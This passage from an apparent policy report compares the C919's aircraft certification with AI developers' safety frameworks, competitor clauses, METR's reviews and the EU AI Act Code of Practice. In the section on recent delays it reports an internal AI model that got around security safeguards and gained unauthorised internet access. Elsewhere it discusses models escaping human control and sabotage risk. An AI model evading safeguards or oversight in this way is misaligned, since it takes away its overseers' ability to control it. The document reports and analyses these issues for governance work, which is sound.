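The Chinese certificate allows airlines in China to register the C919 and fly it at home. Under the Chicago Convention, they can also fly it to other countries.

China Eastern and Air China already fly the C919 to Hong Kong. Euronews' *Can China’s C919 jet take on Boeing and Airbus?* (2026) reports that the aircraft made its first international commercial flight in August 2026, when Air China began a daily service from Beijing to the Mongolian capital, Ulaanbaatar. Mongolia did not have to approve the design, since the aircraft stays on the Chinese register.

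A Mongolian airline that wanted its own C919 would need approval from Mongolia's authority, which COMAC has yet to obtain for this aircraft. Wu (2026), in *Beyond Western Validation*, found that by November 2026 foreign airlines had introduced only COMAC's smaller jet, the C909.

### The European review

COMAC is seeking European approval under an aviation safety agreement that the EU and China signed in 2019. The Council of the European Union's *Agreement on Civil Aviation Safety* (2018) states in its preamble that for one side to accept the other's approvals, they must provide assurance equivalent to its own, and it must have continued confidence in the other's assessments. Aerospace Testing International reported that EASA and the CAAC set up a joint oversight board and adopted detailed working procedures when the agreement came into force.

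The C919 is a completely new airliner, so it needs a technical validation rather than a streamlined one. EASA (2021) explained that it must also add a Chinese manufacturer to a list of accepted production certificate holders, a separate step that concerns how the company builds aircraft rather than designs them.

The C919's validation resumed in 2023 after earlier delays, according to Aero News Journal. The South China Morning Post's *China seeks European approval of C919* reports that in January 2024 the CAAC promised to work harder with EASA so that Chinese aircraft could "go abroad". COMAC had hoped for approval in 2025, but in April that year EASA's executive director, Florian Guillermet, told the French magazine L'Usine Nouvelle that certification would take three to six years, according to AviTrader's *EASA* (2025). That would mean approval between 2028 and 2031. Guillermet did not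 doubt the outcome, and said COMAC was putting a lot of resources and determination into the work, according to Australian Aviation's *China’s C919 narrow-body jet undergoes European flight tests* (2026).

About 80% of the C919's suppliers are American or European, and its engines come from a joint venture between GE Aerospace and the French company Safran. EASA certification could still take three to six years because the agency is concentrating on the overall design and on how these familiar parts work together (Aviación al Día, 2025). Ordinary components can be dangerous in combination, as they were when MCAS connected them on the 737 MAX.

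European test pilots began flying the C919 in Shanghai in January 2026, deliberately stalling and spinning it to gather data that EASA could check against its standards. In July, two unnamed sources said the pilots had found "no major hardware risks" (Chen, 2026, *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*). The flights were nearly finished, but they are part of the third of EASA's four steps, and the sources warned that approval was not imminent. The validation was still under way in late November.

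### Why COMAC has not pursued American approval

COMAC could also ask the FAA to validate the C919. An October 2017 agreement lets the American and Chinese authorities submit applications to each other for every category of aviation product, according to Caixin Global's *China, U.S. Agree on Standards for Aviation Design* (2017). But COMAC's C909, then called the ARJ21, still had no FAA certificate in March 2024, although it had been in commercial service since 2016, Fortune (2024) reported.

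COMAC is probably concentrating on Europe for political reasons, though the evidence is indirect. In 2026 the US Commerce Department was releasing only limited supplies of aircraft parts to COMAC, according to insiders cited in *USA begrenzen Lieferungen von Flugzeugteilen an Comac*, an article on the German site airliners.de. In November, the House of Representatives' select committee on China called on the FAA to bar Chinese-built aircraft from flying in the United States.

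The same site listed the committee's reasons in *US-Ausschuss will in China gebaute Flugzeuge die Zulassung verweigern*. The committee noted that China had never published its report on the 2022 crash of a China Eastern Boeing. That raises a reasonable concern about whether Chinese authorities share safety information, but it has no bearing on the C919's design. The committee also objected to Chinese subsidies for COMAC, which are a trade matter. COMAC has little reason to pay for an FAA review if it expects Washington to keep the aircraft out whatever the review finds.

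European approval would be valuable even without American approval. Guillermet said it has commercial value internationally, and it could help COMAC sell in Africa and Asia, where authorities can base their own work on EASA's.

### How much is known about the C919's safety

The lack of a second certificate does not show that COMAC did less assurance work than Boeing or Airbus. The CAAC may have examined the C919 as thoroughly as EASA would have. GAO's detailed comparison covered only the American and European processes, so it cannot show whether the Chinese process was as thorough.

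The CAAC grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, which shows that it will act against a foreign manufacturer. With the C919, the Chinese government owns the manufacturer and runs the authority that certifies its aircraft. This conflict of interest makes an outside check more valuable, but it is not evidence that the CAAC was lenient.

Direct evidence about the aircraft is thin:

| Evidence | What it supports | Its main weakness |
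|---|---|---|
| Reported findings of EASA's test pilots | They met no major hardware problem in months of demanding flights | It comes from two unnamed people, and the MAX's fatal flaw was in software and in assumptions about pilots |
| Three years of service in China | Airlines can operate the C919 routinely | COMAC had delivered only 37 by July 2026, and a small fleet may take years to reveal a rare fault |
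| First deep maintenance checks, in 2026 | Engineers can see how the structure and systems are ageing | The oldest aircraft have flown for only a few years |
| EASA's estimate of three to six years | EASA expected to need much more work before approving the aircraft | The time could reflect gaps in COMAC's evidence, or just EASA's unfamiliarity with the company |

The maintenance checks matter to the European review because they should provide data on long-term durability, according to Chen (2026), in *China's first C919s get critical 'C-checks' as European regulators watch*. The service record is harder to interpret, because a few dozen C919s flying for three years cannot rule out a fault like the one in MCAS, which came to light only after a crash in a much larger fleet.

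### Orders at home, caution abroad

By April 2025 COMAC had about 1,000 orders for the C919, roughly 10% of global demand for single-aisle aircraft, Aviación al Día reported, citing the analytics company Cirium. COMAC announced 210 more orders at the Zhuhai air show in December 2026. Air China and Sichuan Airlines ordered 20 each and the leasing company SPDB ordered 100, according to *Comac erhält Großaufträge für C919* (2026).

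COMAC has found building the C919 much harder than selling it. Airbus delivered 81 A320-family aircraft in the first three months of 2026, more than twice the total number of C919s COMAC had delivered by that July. CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* reports that COMAC's deliveries fell 35% in 2026 as trade tensions restricted its access to Western engines and electronics.

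Airlines outside China have been cautious. In July 2026 Bryan Foong, who runs the airline business of Malaysia Airlines' parent company, said that Western certification was the "preferred milestone" before the airline would consider the C919. He thought an opportunity might come in 2035 or later. The reason quoted in *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred* (Chen, 2026) is that Malaysia and the countries the airline flies to must accept the certification, and many of them rely on the European and American assessments. An EASA official said in 2024 that no European airline had asked the agency to hurry so that the airline could order the C919.

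COMAC has done better with the C909, which seats about 90. Wu counts nine flying for airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam, where they have carried more than 700,000 passengers. Without a European or American approval for other authorities to rely on, the CAAC has sought acceptance one country at a time:

| Country | Basis for flying the C909 | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | The authority's approval process included emergency-evacuation demonstrations and 100 hours of proving flights | TransNusa had five by late 2025 |
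| Laos | The authority issued a certificate accepting the design | Lao Airlines leases two |
| Vietnam | A Chinese airline supplies the aircraft with its own crews and maintenance, and keeps control of their operation | VietJet hires two |
| Cambodia | The two governments signed a memorandum on civil aviation when the airline placed its order | Air Cambodia agreed to buy 20 in July 2026 |

Brunei has also accepted the C909's airworthiness, and in November 2026 Thailand's authority signed a memorandum with the CAAC on accepting CAAC-approved products. Each country still makes the final decision. Indonesia's demonstrations and test flights show that accepting a Chinese certificate can involve more than paperwork, although they were far less extensive than EASA's ongoing review of the C919.

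Wu notes that TransNusa had backing from a Chinese leasing company, so these early customers are weak evidence of what airlines would choose without such help. COMAC also sent engineers to support these customers. Its trade magazine reported that the two aircraft in Vietnam achieved 99.92% dispatch reliability, the share of departures not delayed by technical faults. This figure is useful to an airline, but it comes from the manufacturer and does not measure the safety of the design.

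### The held-up Airbus deliveries

In 2026 several news organisations reported that China had delayed deliveries of Airbus aircraft to put pressure on EASA over the C919. Airbus confirmed the delay but not the motive.

Airbus delivered 114 aircraft in the first quarter, down from 136 a year earlier. In its results of 28 April, Airbus (2026) mentioned a shortage of Pratt & Whitney engines but no problem in China. On a call with analysts that day, chief executive Guillaume Faury said an "administrative" matter, since resolved, had delayed nearly 20 aircraft bound for China. Finance chief Thomas Toepfer said those aircraft were finished and ready. The number delayed is close to the total fall of 22 deliveries, but Faury also blamed faulty fuselage panels, missing seats and late engines, according to Leeham News' *Airbus 1Q2026 Results* (2026).

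The French newspaper La Tribune first reported the stand-off on 11 May. On 26 May, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the CAAC had spent several months delaying the final approval that lets Airbus jets enter China and begin service, to signal impatience with EASA. *China stalls Airbus approvals to pressure Europe on homegrown Chinese jets* says that Reuters could not immediately verify this, and that Airbus, EASA, the CAAC and COMAC did not immediately answer its questions.

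By 4 June, Reuters had two sources of its own who said that China had "appeared" to hold up the aircraft to put pressure on European regulators (*Airbus delivered 81 jets in May after China logjam eases*, 2026). EASA did not confirm or deny that anyone had pressured it, saying only that its work on the C919 was "progressing with the full cooperation" of the CAAC and COMAC.

The aircraft did reach their customers. On the same day, Aviation Today's *Global Avionics Round-Up from Aircraft Value News (AVN)* (2026) described the slowdown as more than a temporary hiccup, but Airbus then delivered 89 jets in June. *Airbus informally aims for 900 deliveries after strong June, sources say* (Hepher, 2026) reported that Airbus was by then catching up on the delayed Chinese deliveries.

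The reports are consistent with one another and with the confirmed facts, so pressure over the C919 is a plausible explanation. But their sources are anonymous, and some may have been describing the same industry impression.

If the reports are right, the CAAC used a step in its own approval process as a bargaining tool, without citing any defect in the Airbus aircraft. President Trump did much the same when he threatened Bombardier. Canada soon began approving Gulfstream's jets, but EASA had still not approved the C919 months after China let the Airbus aircraft through, so there is no visible sign that EASA gave way. An approval well before 2028, the earliest date Guillermet's estimate allowed, would need a good technical explanation.

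China can also apply pressure by ordering aircraft. In the opinion article *EU isn't just selling aircraft to China. It's helping strengthen a competitor*, Tang (2026) interprets China Eastern's multibillion-dollar Airbus orders as leverage towards a long-term goal, not as a sign that China had stopped caring about the delays in Europe.

This puts EASA in an awkward position, because Airbus, the largest manufacturer it supervises, competes with COMAC. China can accuse EASA of protecting Airbus if it takes a long time, and others may suspect it of protecting Airbus's sales in China if it moves quickly. Giving in to this pressure would do harm well beyond Europe, because Malaysia and other countries that want to rely on EASA's judgement of the C919 would be relying on a decision it had made partly for commercial reasons.

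### Does COMAC need foreign approval?

COMAC's behaviour is some evidence that validation encourages manufacturers to move towards a common standard. COMAC can sell the C919 in China without EASA approval, yet it has spent years on the European review and let European pilots test the aircraft to its limits. To get the EASA certificate, it must meet European requirements even where the CAAC accepted something different.

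EASA's approval covers only the design COMAC submits. If EASA requires a change, COMAC could make it only on aircraft for export and leave the Chinese fleet unchanged, unless the CAAC also requires it. Most people who fly on the C919 might then never benefit from the added assurance.

However, the order book supports the view that a large home market lets a manufacturer do without foreign approval. CAPA thinks demand from Chinese airlines could sustain production even if COMAC makes little progress abroad. COMAC delivered 37 aircraft between 2022 and July 2026, or about 10 a year. Filling 1,000 orders would take a century at that pace and a decade at ten times that pace, so even immediate European approval would hardly increase COMAC's sales in the next few years.

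The market-share threshold in the earlier example with two AI developers depended on a company being able to supply every customer it won. COMAC cannot do this, so for now it loses little by being shut out of a market it has no spare aircraft to serve.

Chinese certification is enough to keep COMAC in business but has not yet made it a major exporter. Its C909, which also lacks Western approval, has been in service for ten years, longer than the C919. It has a secure place in China, but only nine aircraft fly for foreign airlines, and the largest foreign order is for 20.

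Western governments also have leverage over COMAC unrelated to safety assurance, because the C919 depends on imported engines and electronics. COMAC could replace them with Chinese parts, but CAPA warns that this might make it harder to win foreign customers' confidence. New engines would also require more certification work, and EASA would have to review the changed design before European airlines could fly it.

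COMAC should therefore gain more commercially from meeting European requirements as its production grows. It will gain the most if it can one day build more aircraft than Chinese airlines want to buy.

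## What do AI companies' safety frameworks allow when rivals do less?

COMAC must meet European rules to sell the C919 in Europe, whatever its competitors do. AI companies write their own safety frameworks, so they can make their duties depend on what competitors do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines the frameworks that 13 organisations had published by October 2025. At least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicated that they judge a model's danger partly by comparison with competitors' models.

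Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, use the term "marginal risk" for the danger a model adds to some baseline. If a rival already offers a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a second such model may seem to add little danger, and its developer may conclude that the model needs fewer safeguards.

### OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards

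OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, had no competitor clause. OpenAI added one in the second version, in April 2025, which was still its latest that October. The clause concerns a rival that develops or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, the two levels at which OpenAI requires safeguards, without comparable safeguards of its own. OpenAI may then lower its requirements for that type of capability, but only if it:

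- rigorously confirms what the rival has done
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's
- shares information to support that claim

OpenAI must confirm the facts before relaxing its safeguards, so it has to keep them while it is unsure about a rival. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions, and the clause does not define a "meaningful" increase in risk. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still keep its promise to stay more protective than the rival.

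### How Anthropic's clause grew

Anthropic's first framework, published in September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments.

In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause. The new version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

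This clause was in a footnote. At the front of the same document, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, many readers understood this as a firm promise to pause if necessary, and Anthropic failed to correct them.

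Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation.

Under the old version, Anthropic committed to strong future safeguards but could lower them if competitors did less. Under the new version, it commits to weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

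### The three scenarios in Anthropic's current policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Its Appendix A sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
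| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

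A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further.

None of the three situations covers a close competitor with weak safeguards, where the pressure to cut assurance is likely to be strongest. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Uncertainty about competitors also has the opposite effect from the one it has under OpenAI's clause, because Anthropic's promises to delay apply only if it has evidence of what its competitors are doing.

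Some duties apply whatever competitors do. Anthropic must at least maintain its "ASL-3" protections, which include controls against theft of its models and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

Anthropic may consider the industry-wide risk high but go ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. It must then explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If that reasoning plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

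*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold behind the first two situations. The company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to cross the threshold, although it was uncertain.

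If a highly capable model is imminent, Anthropic will need to decide whether it has clear evidence of a lasting lead or strong evidence about the safeguards of every close competitor. Without either, Appendix A does not require it to delay anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so evidence of a lasting lead would be hard to find. Strong evidence about every close competitor's safeguards would be hard to find too.

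### What four other companies say

Google DeepMind went further in February 2025 than it does now. It said then that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it removed that line in September. Williams and colleagues found these references to other developers' models or tools in the versions current that October:

| Company | Version | How others' models or tools can matter |
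|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust its recommended security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download |
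| Amazon | February 2025 | It asks whether a model gives significant help beyond published research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Google's clause affects the safeguards, while the other three companies use the comparison to decide how dangerous a model is. Meta's test could be especially permissive. If two companies have equally dangerous models, each could argue that a catastrophe would be possible without its own model, so neither model would reach the threshold. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. Microsoft and Amazon do not say they would lower safeguards because a competitor had, and Amazon does not explicitly mention competitors' models.

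### The case for conditional promises

Anthropic gives the fullest defence of making safety promises conditional on what rivals do. It argues that the total risk of catastrophe depends on every leading developer. If one careful company pauses while the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic therefore believes it should promise the most demanding measures only if its competitors take them too.

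The premise about total risk is sound for some hazards. If one widely available model can help a terrorist start a pandemic, strong safeguards on every other model may do little to reduce the risk.

The claim about a lone pause is less certain. It depends on how long the pause lasts, how close the competitors are, and whether the world is safer with a careful company in the lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that it is safer, because a leading company can get the others to raise their safety standards in a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

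Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company that held back might therefore slow its competitors a little, as happened in Gan's model of three racing labs. Anthropic fears that careless developers would overtake a careful one that paused, but it acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

Even if Anthropic is right about pausing, its argument does not justify lowering every kind of safeguard. A company can filter out requests for help with biological weapons without stopping its research. The argument is strongest for measures so expensive or slow that a company taking them alone would fall far behind. OpenAI's clause could also apply to cheap safeguards.

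Anthropic also argues that its old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. Failing to admit it could have misled the public about the danger.

Conditional promises can also encourage competitors to be careful. In the earlier two-developer example, a company whose rival was certain to copy its choice would earn 30 with full assurance and 20 by cutting assurance, so it would choose full assurance. But the rival would need to see that choice, and with several competitors, one that did not care could end the arrangement.

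### Why competitors' safeguards are a poor guide

To use a competitor clause properly, a company must know how capable a rival's model is and how well the rival protects it. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can find out either of these things. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was still unsure whether the model had crossed a threshold. A rival's published test results may be incomplete or exaggerated, or may come from different tests. Companies also keep some safeguards secret for security or commercial reasons, and a rival cannot discover all of them by using the model.

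Mistakes are likely to favour cutting safeguards. A company under competitive pressure has reason to overestimate its own protections and underestimate its rival's.

Even with perfect information, weaker safeguards at a second company could increase the risk. For the danger of deliberate misuse to stay the same, three things would have to be true:

- Criminals know about the first company's poorly protected model.
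- They can easily switch to it.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the last unlikely, because models with different strengths can be more dangerous in combination.

Accidents are a clearer problem, because they increase with use. If poorly protected models gave seriously harmful medical advice to one user in a million, a company with 100 million users would harm 100 people. A competitor of the same size that lowered its safeguards to the same level would harm another 100 people just as seriously.

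The risk of losing control of an AI system can also increase with each additional model. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues warn that escaped models might exchange code or strategies, making the combined danger greater.

One company can set off reductions across the industry. Suppose five companies have equally strong safeguards and one drops them. Under a clause like Anthropic's from 2024, each of the other four could cite that company's decision to justify weakening its own safeguards. The least careful company would in effect set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would slow this decline but might not stop it.

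The decline could also be gradual. Each company might accept a small increase in risk that seems reasonable by itself, while nobody tracks the total.

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They note that European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Competitor clauses in AI companies' safety frameworks differ from this minimum standard because they can lower the standard a company must meet when its rivals do less.

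They accept that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, and that a company may see little point in safeguards that do not make the world safer. But they object to using competitors as the baseline without more scrutiny. They also warn companies of a legal risk, because a company that recognises a danger, installs a safeguard and later weakens it would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

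### GovAI's mixed verdict on Anthropic's new policy

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three choices: keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.

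Williams and Freund also welcome what Anthropic added. Its risk reports cover some models that only its own staff use, and explain why the company decided to go ahead. When Williams and Freund wrote, no other leading AI company did this in a structured way. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, so outsiders can see whether it meets them.

Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public attention and perhaps government action. If Anthropic instead publishes a report acknowledging high risk but defending the release, it will probably attract less. Other companies might also copy the weaker promises without the greater openness.

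Williams and Freund believe Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for its competitors. For example, it could have guaranteed minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation. In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would impose duties on all leading developers.

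Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. In April 2026, after Williams and Freund wrote, it tightened one part of this arrangement by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

### Lapses and narrower scope

A clause that permits weaker safeguards is not evidence that a company has weakened them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic invoked its competitor clause in the known lapses at the two companies. Much of the detail about these lapses comes from Anthropic's own disclosures, so it cannot establish whether Anthropic is more or less careful than its competitors.

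In 2024, Anthropic completed one round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, according to the first-year review in its public policy history (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests also lacked basic methods for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work.

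In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the scope of its ASL-3 security standard, eight days before announcing that it was applying ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. The standard already did not cover threats from highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the change also excluded threats from all other sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, which a few dishonest employees would not significantly affect. That may be a sound reason, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before the company needed to meet it.

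A more serious gap lasted about eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic did not run its biological-weapons filters on chats with contractors. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. Competitors' safeguards are hard to compare because public descriptions can be incomplete, and a rival that relied on Anthropic's during those months would have overestimated Anthropic's protection.

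### Safeguards that companies kept or strengthened

Companies have also done more than their frameworks required. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them. In February 2026 it published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, although it had concluded that the model was below the threshold that required a similar analysis.

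Anthropic also set itself a goal of finding ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that, by the company's own assessment, it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

Two recent delays are the clearest evidence that a company can act alone. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident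 had prompted the decision.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

Amodei called Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks "substantial" because its American competitors are so close, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He promised to extend the delay if safety had not improved enough by January. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but one day's trading cannot show what investors thought of the delay.

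These decisions weaken the claim that a leading company cannot slow down unless its competitors do. But the delays are short and voluntary, and neither decision shows that a company would hold back a finished model for a year while its rivals sold theirs.

### What outside reviewers found

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for the testing group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

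Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

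This makes the low rating less reassuring. If the risk is low because the models have limited abilities, it could rise as they improve, and Anthropic would then depend more on the safeguards that the reviewers doubted.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any text, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The FAA and EASA can refuse to certify an aircraft if the evidence is inadequate, but METR could only publish its criticism.

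In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

METR had much greater access for its next review, in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it found that the company had plausibly crossed its threshold for automated research by then.

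The disagreement was over a narrow margin. In August Anthropic had said that its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

Anthropic had revised its definition of that threshold on 8 July, a week before the date the report covered. Under the revised definition, progress does not cross the threshold if its overall pace stays constant or slows, even if AI tools make it much faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which had been difficult to define.

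When Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold after all, it relied partly on forecasts of future models. It had not let METR publish some of its forecasts, because it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check why Anthropic considers the threshold met.

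## Does the EU Code of Practice put the same duty on every AI developer?

AI companies can rewrite their own safety frameworks, but not their legal duties under the European Union's AI Act. This 2024 law binds any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. The Code of Practice describes one way to fulfil some of the Act's duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still obey the Act.

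### The binding law

A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 53 of the Act, every company that provides one in the EU must:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models
- give businesses that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
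- publish a summary of the content it used for training

A company that releases a model under a free and open licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". This is a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could seriously affect public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the models, including by attacking their safeguards, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and other cyberattacks. A statement by the Code's chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of such a model in 2025.

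The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A common estimate of that number is six times the model's active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses at each step) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a third of the threshold. Yet DeepSeek reported results close to those of the best American chat models of the time.

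An efficient developer could therefore stay below the threshold with a model as capable as a rival's, much as an aircraft manufacturer can avoid an evacuation demonstration by fitting only 44 seats. But the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach, and a company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception.

### What signing the Code does

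The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect. Independent experts wrote its three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and the safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55.

The European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, which should reduce their paperwork and give them more legal certainty. Other companies must demonstrate compliance another way. The Code resembles an accepted means of compliance in aviation, such as the DO-178C software standard. A company may use a different method, but it must then persuade the authority that the method is good enough.

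According to the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the EU AI Act.

### From framework to incident report

Under the safety chapter, a company writes a safety framework. For each of the main risks, the framework defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the company's models have not reached, and describes the safeguards each tier would need. It also estimates when the company will have a model that passes the highest tier they have reached. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before putting its model on the market, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must review the framework at least once a year and explain every change.

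The company then identifies the model's risks. It must always consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- large-scale cyberattacks
- loss of human control over the model
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

This sets a common minimum scope, which the companies' own frameworks lack.

Next, the company analyses each risk using state-of-the-art tests. Testers must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out the model's abilities. The chapter suggests giving them at least 20 business days for most tests. The company must also run lighter tests throughout development and complete a full assessment before the model goes on the market.

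The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a margin for weak tests and for safeguards that might fail. If the risks are not acceptable, it must add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model, and assess it again. But the company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify them, but the chapter sets no common limit, so two signatories with equally dangerous models could reach different decisions.

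Possible safeguards include filtering the model's answers and releasing the model in stages. For security, a signatory must plan for attacks by insiders and by outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

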